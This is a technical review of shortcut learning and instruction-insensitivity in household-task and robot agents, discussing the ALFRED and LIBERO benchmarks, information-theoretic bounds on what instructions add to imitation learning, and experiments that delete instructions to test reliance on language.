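# Shortcut learning and instruction-insensitivity in household-task agents

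## Household-task agents, ALFRED, and what it means to ignore an instruction

A household-task agent is a computer program that controls a robot, or a simulated body in a simulated home, to do chores that a person requests in ordinary language, such as rinsing a mug, putting two pencils in a drawer, or heating a slice of potato. Many such agents learn from demonstrations. An expert performs each chore many times, someone attaches a written instruction to each performance, and a neural network learns to reproduce the expert's actions from the camera images and the text. Researchers then test the agent on similar chores and count how many it completes.

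An agent can score well while making little use of its instruction. If a kitchen with a mug beside the sink is nearly always paired with the task of washing the mug, the agent can infer the task from the image alone. Researchers have looked for this failure first in agents tested on the ALFRED benchmark and later in robot policies built on large pretrained models.

### One episode of ALFRED

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark of the same name (Action Learning From Realistic Environments and Directives), a shared set of training data and tests inside AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. An episode begins with the agent standing in a room it can only partly see. It receives a picture from its own viewpoint and a text that gives a goal, such as "Put a clean rag on the top shelf of a barred rack," followed by step-by-step instructions. In this example,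 the instructions are roughly to turn round and go to the rack, pick up the rag, go to the sink on the left, put the rag in the sink and run the water, go back to the rack, and put the rag on the top shelf.

At each time step the agent chooses one of thirteen actions. Five move the body or tilt the camera (MoveAhead, RotateLeft, RotateRight, LookUp, LookDown), seven act on an object (Pickup, Put, Open, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff, Slice), and Stop ends the episode. To act on an object, the agent must also produce a mask that covers the object's pixels in the current image. The simulator picks the object whose true outline best overlaps the mask. Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022) explain in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* that ALFRED abstracts away the mechanics of grasping, so a Pickup or an Open succeeds if the agent is looking at the object from close enough. Washing the rag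 therefore takes four actions at the sink: Put, ToggleOn, ToggleOff and Pickup.

When an episode ends, the simulator checks the state of the room against the goal. It cuts an episode off after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions, such as walking into a wall. If the task was to put a hot potato slice on the counter, the agent succeeds when any slice of potato is hot and rests on any counter top. A second, more lenient measure is the share of goal conditions the agent met. The potato task has four, and an agent that slices the potato and carries a slice to the counter without heating it meets two. Neither measure depends on how the agent reached the final state, so an agent that ignores "go to the sink on the left" but still washes the rag gets full marks.

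A planning program generated the demonstrations using complete information about each room, which the agent never has. Shridhar and colleagues collected 8,055 demonstrations, averaging 50 actions each. Crowd workers watched a video of each one, wrote an instruction for every highlighted segment, and summarized the whole task in a goal sentence. At least three workers described each demonstration, which gave 25,743 annotations. The tasks fall into seven types: pick up an object and place it somewhere; stack one object in another and place both; place two objects of the same kind; clean, heat or cool an object and place it (three separate types); and examine an object under a lamp. The object, destination and room vary within each type.

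Of the 120 rooms, 108 appear in training. The validation and test sets each have a seen split, with new demonstrations in training rooms, and an unseen split, with demonstrations in rooms absent from training (four for validation and eight for the test). In both splits, the objects and the agent start from random positions.

Each highlighted segment of a demonstration corresponds to a subgoal, one step of the task, and an ALFRED task has 7.5 of them on average. The rag task has six: go to the rack, pick up the rag, go to the sink, clean the rag, go to the rack, and put the rag down. In *ALFRED-L*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2022) call such an ordered sequence of subgoals a task structure, and they count only seven in the benchmark. That count is a little coarse, since a chore with a slice of potato starts with fetching a knife, unlike one with a whole potato. Still, as they point out, navigation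 and manipulation typically alternate, though the agent can pick up a knife and cut a potato from the same spot. The last subgoal is always a manipulation, so no training example asks the agent to walk somewhere and stop there. An agent that has just arrived at a table can therefore expect to handle something on it, regardless of the instructions, and Akula and colleagues later built new test splits around this expectation.

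Shridhar and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. When they sampled combinations of task type, room, object and destination, they favoured whatever was still rare in the dataset, so that knowing one of the four would reveal little about the others. They said they wanted to weaken priors such as ignoring the language and always carrying out a common task. This sampling makes the room less predictive of the task, but the order of steps within a task remains as regular as before because the task type fixes it.

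### The agents that researchers trained on it

The ALFRED agents described here all learn by imitation. Training adjusts a policy to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw and was told. The policy assigns probability π(a | o, ℓ) to action a after observations o and instruction ℓ. For each step t of each demonstration, training lowers the loss −log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ), where aₜ is the expert's action and oₜ is the observations up to that step. This loss falls whenever the expert's action becomes more probable, whether the policy relied on the observations, the instruction or both.

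Shridhar and colleagues supplied the baseline, Seq2Seq, which consists mainly of two recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one element at a time). The first encodes the goal sentence and step-by-step instructions as a single string of words. The second combines a weighted summary of those words with the current image and previous action, and outputs the next action and its mask.

Singh, Bhambri and colleagues (2020), in *Factorizing Perception and Policy for Interactive Instruction Following*, split this work between two streams. In their model, MOCA, one stream chooses the action and the other predicts the class of object to act on. A separately trained segmentation network then outlines the object. The researchers also added a rule for getting unstuck, because the expert never bumps into furniture and so imitation can't teach the agent what to do after a collision.

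*Hierarchical Task Learning from Language Instructions with Unified Transformers and Self-Monitoring* (Zhang and Chai, 2021) presents HiTuT, an agent that first predicts its next subgoal, such as Pickup(Mug), from the current image, the goal sentence and the subgoals so far. It uses the step-by-step instruction only afterwards, to predict the actions for that subgoal. If the pickup fails, the agent goes back to the preceding subgoal, Goto(Mug), and tries another path.

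*Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Pashevich, Schmid and Sun, 2021) introduces the Episodic Transformer, or E.T. It uses a transformer rather than a recurrent memory to process the instruction together with every image and action since the episode began, which helps with references such as "where you were standing previously". E.T.+Synth is a version trained with additional computer-generated demonstrations.

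All of these agents failed most of their tasks. On the test set, Zhang and Chai list success rates of 4.0% in seen rooms and 0.4% in unseen rooms for Seq2Seq, 22.1% and 5.3% for MOCA, and 21.3% and 13.9% for HiTuT. Pashevich and colleagues reached 38.4% and 8.5% using synthetic data. People operating the simulator by keyboard and mouse completed 91% of a sample of tasks in unseen rooms. The agents' low scores limit any experiment that alters the instruction and looks for a drop, because the success rate of an agent that completes one task in twenty can fall by at most five percentage points.

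### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

Newer agents begin from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text that can, for example, find a named object in a photograph. Further training on robot demonstrations produces a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The appeal, as *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, is that the robot would draw on everything the pretrained model has learned about words and things. The usual training method is still imitation.

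Four VLAs recur in the experiments. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of the open model OpenVLA with a revised fine-tuning recipe, and it predicts a short run of movements, a "chunk", all at once. The company Physical Intelligence developed π0 and its successor π0.5. Both start from the vision-language model PaliGemma (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing Is Not Reaching*), and both use a second network, the action expert, to produce movements. In π0.5 the action expert starts from random noise and turns it into a chunk through small corrections, a procedure called flow matching. At each correction the network predicts a direction v from the current chunk, the images and the instruction, and adds a small multiple of v to the chunk. The initial noise is independent of the instruction, so the instruction can affect the movement only through v. Nvidia's GR00T has a similar division of labour. In both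 GR00T and π0, according to Lian and colleagues, the action network typically receives the internal representations of all the input, image and text together. The part of the model that moves the arm therefore has access to the instruction, though the instruction may not affect the movement.

Researchers commonly test these models on LIBERO, a benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed to study robots that learn one task after another without forgetting. VLA researchers instead usually train on many of its tasks at once. A simulated robot arm handles kitchen and household objects and, unlike in ALFRED, has to actually grasp them. Human operators steered the arm to record 50 demonstrations of each task. Success again depends on the state of the world. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the simulator checks that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside.

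VLA papers mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks each. Liu and colleagues designed every suite except Long to vary one thing at a time. The observation in the last column comes from *LangForce*.

| Suite | What the ten tasks ask for | Tasks per scene |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Put a bowl on a plate; a second, identical bowl stands elsewhere, and the places change from task to task | Mostly one |
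| LIBERO-Object | Pick up and place an object, a different one in each task | Mostly one |
| LIBERO-Goal | Different goals with the same objects in the same arrangement | Ten |
| LIBERO-Long | Several manipulations in sequence | Mostly one |

The difference in the last column matters because it can determine whether a policy needs the instruction. If each scene in LIBERO-Object goes with one task, a policy can recognise the scene and carry out its task without linking any word to anything, although *Libra-VLA* (2026) presents the suite as a test of visual grounding, the linking of words to the things they refer to in the current scene. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start from the same view, with the same bowl, stove and drawer, so a policy cannot tell from the picture which task the user wants.

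Objects also start in nearly the same place each time. In the example scene file that Liu and colleagues print, the bowl starts inside a square about five centimetres wide. An arm that has learned where the bowl usually is needs only a small visual correction to find it.

### Shortcuts, and two ways of changing a task

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the now standard description of a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes,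 because it had learned to classify them by position rather than appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

Rules based on shape, size or position all give the right answer on an ordinary test, where the examples come from the same source as the training data, so the score can't show which rule the network follows. That takes examples in which the cues disagree. Overfitting, by contrast, shows up on an ordinary test, because an overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails even on new ones of the same kind. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the "intended" rule depends on who is judging, but there is little room for dispute when an agent takes orders, since it should follow its instructions.

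Testing agents in unseen rooms, as ALFRED does, can expose some shortcuts and miss others. An agent that has memorised where the fridge stands in one kitchen will do badly in a new one, because the fridge may be somewhere else. But the chores in the new kitchen have the same seven task structures, so an agent that has memorised the usual order of steps can still rely on it.

An agent is instruction-insensitive if its behaviour changes little, or changes wrongly, when its instruction changes in a way that calls for different behaviour. The term describes only the behaviour. A shortcut is one possible cause, and another is a vocabulary too small for the new request.

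The phrase "in a way that calls for different behaviour" is the most important part of that definition. Suppose every demonstration in a certain kitchen shows the same chore, with the instruction "rinse the mug and put it in the coffee machine". A bowl also stands on the counter, untouched in every demonstration. After training, the agent completes the chore in 90 of 100 trials.

Now the user says "give the mug a quick wash, then set it in the coffee maker". This is a nuisance change, a change of wording or appearance, such as new curtains, that leaves the required action the same. If the mug still ends up clean and in the coffee maker 90 times out of 100, the agent is robust to this change.

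Next the user says "rinse the bowl and put it on the table". This is a counterfactual change, one that makes a different action correct. If the agent still washes the mug and puts it in the coffee machine in 90 of 100 trials, its success rate at the old chore is unchanged, but it has disobeyed the user in all 90. The consistency that was desirable under the paraphrase is now a failure. An agent that simply does the usual chore in this kitchen would produce both results, so testing it with the paraphrase alone could not have exposed the problem.

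A counterfactual change can also alter the scene and keep the instruction. If someone moves the mug from the sink to the windowsill, the instruction is still "rinse the mug", but the arm has to move differently. Tests on LIBERO use both kinds of change. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) assigns other feasible instructions to familiar LIBERO scenes, and Zhang and colleagues also swap the positions of objects under the same instruction.

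An agent that ignores the new instruction scores 90% when tested on the old chore and zero when tested on the new one. But an agent that went straight for the bowl and dropped it could also score zero on the new chore. Zhang and colleagues therefore record where the gripper first closes, to distinguish reaching for the wrong object from fumbling the right one.

Deleting words fits neither category neatly. Removing "on the left" from "go to the sink on the left" doesn't change which sink is meant in a bathroom with one sink, but it makes the instruction ambiguous in a bathroom with two. In LIBERO-Spatial, which has a pair of identical bowls, only the phrase describing the bowl's location identifies the right one. How much a deletion should hurt an agent's performance therefore depends on how much of the missing information the agent can still get from the room, the goal sentence and the remaining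 words.

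## Why learning from demonstrations can leave the instruction unused

In imitation learning, the instruction matters only as far as it helps predict the expert's next action. Lian and colleagues use information theory to set an upper limit on how much the instruction can improve that prediction.

### How much the instruction can add to the picture

Let v be what the camera shows, ℓ the instruction and a the expert's actions. (Papers on flow matching also use v for a direction of movement, but here it means the view.) The entropy H of a quantity measures how uncertain it is, in bits. A certain outcome has 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1, and a choice among n equally likely options has log₂ n. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains, on average over the training data, for someone who has seen the view. H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has also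 watched the expert act. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information of instruction and actions:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The inequality holds because H(ℓ | a, v) can't be negative, so observing the expert's action can't reduce uncertainty about the instruction by more than the amount that remains after seeing the view.

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(ℓ; a | v) also equals H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ), the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the actions. This form connects the bound to training. Averaged over the data, the loss −log π(a | v, ℓ) can't fall below H(a | v, ℓ), and a policy reaches that minimum if its probabilities match the expert's. For a policy that sees only the view, the minimum is H(a | v). The best vision-only policy therefore has a loss exactly I(ℓ; a | v) higher than the best policy that also sees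 the instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that if H(ℓ | v) is at most a small ε, ignoring the instruction raises the minimum loss by at most ε.

Suppose each chore in the kitchen with a mug and a bowl has one fixed wording, and the expert's actions always show which chore it is. If every demonstration is of the mug chore, H(ℓ | v) is 0 bits and the vision-only policy loses nothing.

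If 95% of the demonstrations show the mug chore and 5% the bowl chore, all from the same opening view, the entropy of the chore is 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or about 0.29 bits. The log-losses of successive actions add up, so for a policy that remembers the episode so far, ignoring the instruction adds 0.29 bits to the log-loss of the whole episode. Over 50 actions, the average length of an ALFRED demonstration, this is less than 0.006 bits per action. A policy that always washes the mug would also succeed in up to 95% of tests drawn from the same mixture.

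With ten equally likely tasks, the entropy rises to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A vision-only policy completes each task with a probability that can't depend on the instruction. If no single run can satisfy two goals, these probabilities sum to at most 1, so average success over the ten instructions is at most 10%. LIBERO-Goal comes close to this case, and Lian and colleagues measured 9.8% success there without the instruction.

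Spread over 50 actions, even 3.3 bits is only 0.07 bits per action. A small difference in average training loss can therefore accompany a large difference in success, because nearly all of the difference in loss comes from the few moments when the tasks diverge. Once the gripper is holding the bowl above the drawer, for example, the image shows which task is under way.

Each demonstration in a robot dataset contains many images but only one instruction, and Xu and colleagues infer from this that most images nearly determine the instruction. That may also be true of most images in LIBERO-Goal, but the opening image is compatible with ten instructions, and the policy has to choose between them at that point. The ratio of images to instructions doesn't show whether different tasks share a view when the policy has to choose, which is what matters.

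Adding a thousand kitchens to the dataset would still leave H(ℓ | v) at zero if each kitchen came with only its own single chore. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts in large robot datasets to a similar pattern: the datasets combine many smaller collections that each have little variety and differ sharply from one another.

The ceiling can also be misleading because paraphrases raise it without making the instruction more useful for predicting actions. At least three people described each ALFRED demonstration, so someone who knew the chore would still be unsure of the wording. That uncertainty increases H(ℓ | v) but not I(ℓ; a | v), because the expert's actions are the same under every description.

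Measuring these quantities is difficult. Lian and colleagues estimated H(ℓ | v) on LIBERO-Goal from how badly a trained model predicts the instruction's text given the image. They obtained 8.51 nats per token for an ordinary policy and 9.47 for LangForce (a nat is about 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or part of one). They took the higher figure as a sign that LangForce preserves the scene's real ambiguity. But LIBERO-Goal has only ten possible instructions, so the entropy of an entire instruction is at most 2.3 nats. The figures seem to reflect how poorly both models predict text after robot training more than how ambiguous the scenes are.

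ALFRED is further than most of LIBERO from the case where each scene has only one task. Shridhar and colleagues used 2,685 combinations of task type, object, destination and room, or about 22 per room. If these were equally likely and the opening view gave no hint, the instruction would provide about 4.5 bits of information about the task. A policy that only recognises the room should therefore do badly on ALFRED.

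### When the instruction alone is enough

A policy that needs its instruction may still fail to connect it to the scene. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe this converse of the vision-only case in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. If each instruction always goes with a narrow range of movements, a policy can learn to match instructions to movements without learning to find the object. LIBERO makes this easy because each object starts within a few centimetres of the same spot in every demonstration of a task.

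The paper compares two idealised policies. A grounded policy works out what the instruction ℓ refers to, finds it in the current scene s, and acts on it. This policy is π(a | g(s, r(ℓ))), where r(ℓ) is the thing the words refer to and g locates it in the scene. An instruction-keyed lookup is π(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) is the demonstrated instruction most similar to ℓ in the model's internal representation. If the user asks for something new, the lookup produces the movement demonstrated for the most similar old request.

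Both policies fit the demonstrations, and recording the same reach another thousand times would not distinguish them. A wider range of expert movements under the same instruction would. Chen and colleagues call this range conditional action support. For example, if the bowl is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, "pick up the bowl" no longer identifies a single reach.

Their argument for flow matching, the training method behind π0.5 and GR00T, goes as follows:

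1. Training takes an expert movement a and random noise a₀, and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1. The mixture is x = (1 − t)a₀ + ta.
2. The network receives x, t, the image and the instruction, and predicts the direction from the noise to the expert's movement, a − a₀. Training penalises the squared error.
3. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of a − a₀ over all training cases with the same inputs.
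4. If the instruction fixes the movement a, a little algebra gives a − a₀ = (a − x)/(1 − t). The right-hand side depends only on x, t and the instruction, so the image is unnecessary.

Real demonstrations of a task differ slightly, so a policy that ignored the image would perform slightly worse. Chen and colleagues therefore allow the image to shape the details of the movement. An arm could choose its target from the sentence alone, then use the camera to correct for a few centimetres of displacement. Such a policy responds to both words and images but would still reach for the wrong object if someone swapped the bowl with a cup.

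### Habits carried by the agent's own history

An agent can also learn to predict the expert's next action from the previous one. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This fits the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. They call it causal confusion when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions instead of on what caused them.

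To reproduce the problem, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for simulated control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted unseen expert actions better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in which access to the car's past positions improved prediction on held-out recordings but raised the number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5.

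In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues study the most common case, a policy that repeats the expert's previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action is right at every step of the recording except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. If that policy drove the car, it would never pull away. Wen and colleagues expect such copying when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from its observations, which it can often do by comparing two successive images.

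They tested this on six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six cases, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's, and the more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

ALFRED meets both conditions to some extent. Seq2Seq and E.T. receive past actions as inputs, and navigation and manipulation alternate in a nearly fixed order. Once the agent has put a rag in the sink to wash it, the next three actions are the same no matter how the annotator phrased the instruction.

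The information argument also applies to this habit. Let h be everything the agent has seen and done so far. For the next action aₜ, I(ℓ; aₜ | h) is at most H(aₜ | h), because the instruction can't remove more uncertainty about the action than exists without it. At the sink, H(aₜ | h) is close to zero, so the instruction can add almost no information about the next action, even in a room with 22 possible chores. The agent still needs the instruction to choose the object and the destination, so it may use the nouns and neglect the words that describe the sequence.

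An agent that follows a habitual order of steps can pass ALFRED's ordinary tests, unlike a car that never pulls away, which fails its first road test. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar household example. If a cup always stands beside a bowl while a robot learns to make coffee, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. This causes no problems as long as the two stay together.

Researchers disagree about the diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work attributes the problem to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. In covariate shift, an agent's own mistakes lead it into situations absent from the demonstrations. The usual remedy is to ask the expert what to do in those situations. Shridhar and colleagues point out that this is hard in ALFRED, since an agent that has sliced the only apple in the kitchen can no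 longer deliver a whole one. Asking the expert would probably not correct a habitual order of steps either, because an expert still carrying out the same seven kinds of task would keep demonstrating the same order.

### What the theory leaves open

The bound doesn't support Lian and colleagues' claim that the vanishing mutual information amounts to "theoretically preventing the model from learning any dependency" between actions and language beyond what the view already captures. If every demonstration in the kitchen is of the mug chore, one policy could ignore the text and wash the mug, while another could wash whatever object the text names. Both predict every training action equally well, so the loss doesn't favor either, but the bound doesn't prevent training from producing the second policy.

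*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the standard reference for cases where good performance on the training data and on similar test data does not show which of several rules a model has learned. The two kitchen policies differ only when someone asks for the bowl. That request never occurs in training, so it has no weight in the average that defines I(ℓ; a | v). Chen and colleagues are more careful, concluding only that narrow demonstrations permit a lookup.

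So something besides the data, such as the initial weights or the training procedure, must determine which rule a policy learns. Xu and colleagues (2025) argued that the vision-only policy is simpler because it ignores the text, and concluded that the learned model will be vision-only. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added that gradient descent is biased towards this simpler solution when the action expert starts from random weights. This claim about optimisation is plausible but needs its own evidence. A pretrained vision-language model can already connect the word "bowl" to a bowl in an image, and using that connection might be easier than learning a new association between kitchens and chores.

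Their results suggest that the training procedure matters. In a simulated pick-and-place test with objects absent from training, their network succeeded in 56% of trials when they trained all of it together from the start, and in 84% when they first trained the action expert on images and movements alone. This difference is compatible with the bound, which applies to the best possible policies and does not determine which policy a given procedure finds.

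The theory is more useful as a source of predictions. The three rules lead to different behaviour when a test breaks the pattern of the training data:

| Test | Scene shortcut | Instruction-keyed lookup | Habitual order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the instruction where each scene has one task | Success barely changes | Success falls | The order survives, but objects and places may be wrong |
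| Give a new instruction in a familiar scene | The scene's usual task | The demonstrated task with the most similar instruction | The usual order, perhaps with the new object |
| Swap two objects and keep the instruction | The usual movement to the old place | The usual movement to the old place | The usual order, which is still correct |
| Ask the agent to walk to a table and stop | The scene's usual task | The demonstrated task with the most similar instruction | The agent arrives and handles something |

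Swapping objects can't distinguish the scene shortcut from the lookup, and giving a new instruction may not either. If the agent carries on with the old task, it may have ignored the text, or the old instruction may have been the closest match to the new one. A switch to another task it was trained on is more informative, because an agent that ignored the text would not be expected to switch. Chen and colleagues sometimes observed such switches with π0.5.

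## Experiments that delete the instruction or part of it

The simplest test of whether an agent needs its instruction is to remove it. Researchers can train a second policy without any text and compare it with the ordinary one, which shows how well a policy can do on a benchmark using only its other inputs. They can also blank out the text when testing the ordinary policy, which shows how much that particular policy depends on it. The two methods can give widely different results on the same benchmark.

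### Early baselines and ALFRED's own ablations

The practice is older than ALFRED. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) tested published agents that move through indoor scenes, either to follow a route description or to answer a question such as "What color is the bathtub?" They replaced the images, the text or both with zeros and retrained the network, leaving it otherwise unchanged. The navigating agents still received their previous action and a list of available moves.

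Some agents with part of their input removed outperformed the full agents. In Room-to-Room, a navigation benchmark built from images of real homes, an agent with text but no images reached its destination in 22.1% of runs in unfamiliar houses, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. In one question-answering benchmark, an agent that saw the images but not the question stopped an average of 4.11 metres from the target, compared with 4.17 metres for the full agent. Even an agent with neither images nor text slightly outperformed Room-to-Room's published baseline, which walks in a random direction. The agent's own last action was enough to exploit regularities in the routes, such as the fact that an expert seldom turns left straight after turning right.

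The training method also mattered. In those runs, the agent always followed the expert's path during training, as the ALFRED agents do. When Thomason and colleagues let the Room-to-Room agent act on its own predictions during training and corrected it afterwards, the full agent reached 21.8% in unfamiliar houses and the text-only agent 13.9%. An input that seems useless may therefore be one that the agent didn't learn to use under a particular training method.

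They recommended that every new benchmark report both an image-only and a text-only agent. All three of them went on to work on ALFRED, and Shridhar and colleagues followed the advice, also separating the goal sentence from the step-by-step instructions. These are their validation results for Seq2Seq, in percent:

| What the agent receives | Tasks completed, seen rooms | Goal conditions met, seen rooms | Tasks completed, unseen rooms | Goal conditions met, unseen rooms |
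|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Text only | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| Images and goal sentence | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| Images and step-by-step instructions | 2.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Images and all text | 2.4 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Images and all text, with progress monitoring | 3.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |

Progress monitoring is extra training in which the agent estimates how much of the task it has finished. Shridhar and colleagues concluded that an agent needs both vision and language for ALFRED tasks. The evidence from seen rooms supports this conclusion but rests on few successes. The seen validation split has 820 annotated episodes, so success rates of 2.4% and 3.7% mean about 20 and 30 completed tasks. In unseen rooms, even the complete agent completes almost no tasks, and removing the text has no detectable effect.

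They also tested subgoals one at a time, by moving the agent along the expert's path to the start of a subgoal and letting it continue. In seen rooms, the agent without text scored 28% on going to a place, against 49% for the agent with text. The scores were 22% and 32% for picking something up, and 64% and 82% for cleaning. The two agents did about equally well on heating and cooling, because a microwave works the same way whatever is inside it.

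Multiplying these scores over the six subgoals of the rag task gives 2.5% with text and 0.2% without, close to the 2.4% and 0.0% in the table. The calculation is crude because it treats the subgoals as independent and the scores include a penalty for detours. But it shows how an agent can complete many single steps without text and still finish almost no whole tasks.

The first ALFRED agent depended on language, specifically on the step-by-step instructions. When given only the goal sentence, it completed about one episode in 820.

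### Removing directions, and removing the steps

Two years later, stronger agents made a more informative test possible. Akula and colleagues ran two deletion experiments, E1 and E2, on six models.

E1 edits the text only at test time, removing every word or phrase about direction or spatial relations from both the goal sentence and the steps. For example, an instruction to turn left, then right, then towards the sink on the right-hand side becomes "Turn sink". An instruction to take four steps forward and three to the left and stop beside the toilet becomes "Walk turn stop toilet". According to E1, such words make up 81% of the text in ALFRED's instructions.

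E2 removes all the step-by-step instructions and keeps the goal sentence intact. The researchers retrained each model from scratch without the steps, so the agent never learned to expect them.

The table gives the percentage of validation tasks completed, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. "E.T. without pretraining" is the Episodic Transformer trained without its language pretraining.

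| Model | Seen: original | Seen: E1 | Seen: E2 | Unseen: original | Unseen: E1 | Unseen: E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E.T. | 31.5 | 20.3 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| E.T. without pretraining | 26.2 | 17.9 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E.T.+Synth | 44.7 | 35.2 | 44.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| HiTuT | 25.2 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| MOCA | 19.1 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Seq2Seq | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

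Akula and colleagues conclude from both experiments that the models are not sensitive enough to the loss of language. The E1 results fit this conclusion badly. An agent that ignored its instructions would have lost no successes, but every model except Seq2Seq, which had almost no successes to begin with, lost between 20% and 43% of them. E.T.'s success rate in seen rooms fell from nearly a third to a fifth.

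The researchers had expected the agents to be unable to navigate or identify objects without the directions, but performance dropped less than that. It is hard to say how large the drop should have been, because the edited text still names the sink and the toilet, and a person told "turn sink" in a bathroom would probably find the sink. The experiment did not measure how well people do with the stripped instructions, which would have provided a standard.

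E1 could also overestimate how much the agents rely on directions. None of the models were trained on sentences like "Walk turn stop toilet", so part of the performance loss may come from the odd wording. Replacing the directions with an equal number of neutral words, or deleting an equal number of words at random, would have helped separate these causes.

### Why tasks fail when single steps still succeed

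The subgoal results for E.T.+Synth look more like insensitivity. Under E1, cleaning was the only subgoal to lose 7% or more of its score, falling from 88.4% to 74.1% in seen rooms and from 91.2% to 74.3% in unseen rooms. Success at going to a place in unseen rooms rose slightly, from 50.7% to 52.8%. Under E2, scores hardly changed. Akula and colleagues took these small differences as a reason to doubt that the models use language effectively.

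But small losses add up over a long task. An agent that loses 3% of its success rate on each of 7.5 subgoals loses about a fifth of its success on whole tasks, the same share that E.T.+Synth lost in seen rooms.

This explanation does not work in unseen rooms, where E.T.+Synth lost more than a third of its successes. Multiplying the changes in its subgoal scores there gives no loss at all for a task that involves heating an object. Something must go wrong in full episodes that does not happen when the agent starts each subgoal from the expert's position.

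Akula and colleagues found a likely cause by examining the last mistake in each failed episode. Most failures happened while the agent was supposed to be walking somewhere, and the last mistake was typically trying to pick something up or put something down on the way. Deleting the directions made the agent do this more often, even with no suitable object in view. ALFRED allows a limited number of failed actions, and an agent that keeps trying to pick up objects that aren't there soon uses them up.

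We would expect these errors from an agent that has learned that a walk always ends with handling an object. With "three steps forward" in the instruction, the agent can work out how long to keep walking. Without those words, it has to judge from the image when it has arrived, and it seems to do so too early. If so, E.T.+Synth uses both the directions and the usual order of steps, and relies mainly on the usual order when the directions are missing.

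The researchers also tested the models with the text but no images. Success fell to 0% in both seen and unseen rooms, which they took as a sign that vision influences the models more than language does. The comparison is uneven because an ALFRED agent must outline an object's pixels to interact with it, which it can hardly do without images, however carefully it follows the text. Shridhar and colleagues found that their text-only agent met a few goal conditions by memorising outlines for objects such as microwaves, which usually appear in the middle of the image.

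### What E2 leaves in place

Removing the steps lowered E.T.'s score by only 0.4 percentage points in seen rooms. Akula and colleagues infer that the models "fail to make effective use of the language instructions". But every agent in E2 still received the goal sentence, which names the object, what to do to it and where to put it, and the task type determines the order of the steps. E2 therefore shows that the step-by-step instructions are nearly redundant for an agent that has the goal sentence and the images. It doesn't show how an agent would perform without any language.

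Unlike the goal sentence, the steps include where things are. In a footnote, Akula and colleagues argue that an agent that finishes a task without this information may be exploiting a bias in the environment, such as remembered locations. HiTuT could have remembered locations in seen rooms, but it had never visited the unseen rooms, where it completed 11.5% of tasks without the steps and 12.4% with them. There, it may have looked around until the object came into view, or searched in the kinds of places where such objects usually are.

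E1 and E2 seem to conflict, because removing some of the words lowers performance far more than removing most of the text. Training can explain this, since an agent trained with directions learns to use them and performs worse without them, while one trained without them learns another way to reach the same score. Deleting all the steps at test time, without retraining, would have shown how much of the difference in results is due to training.

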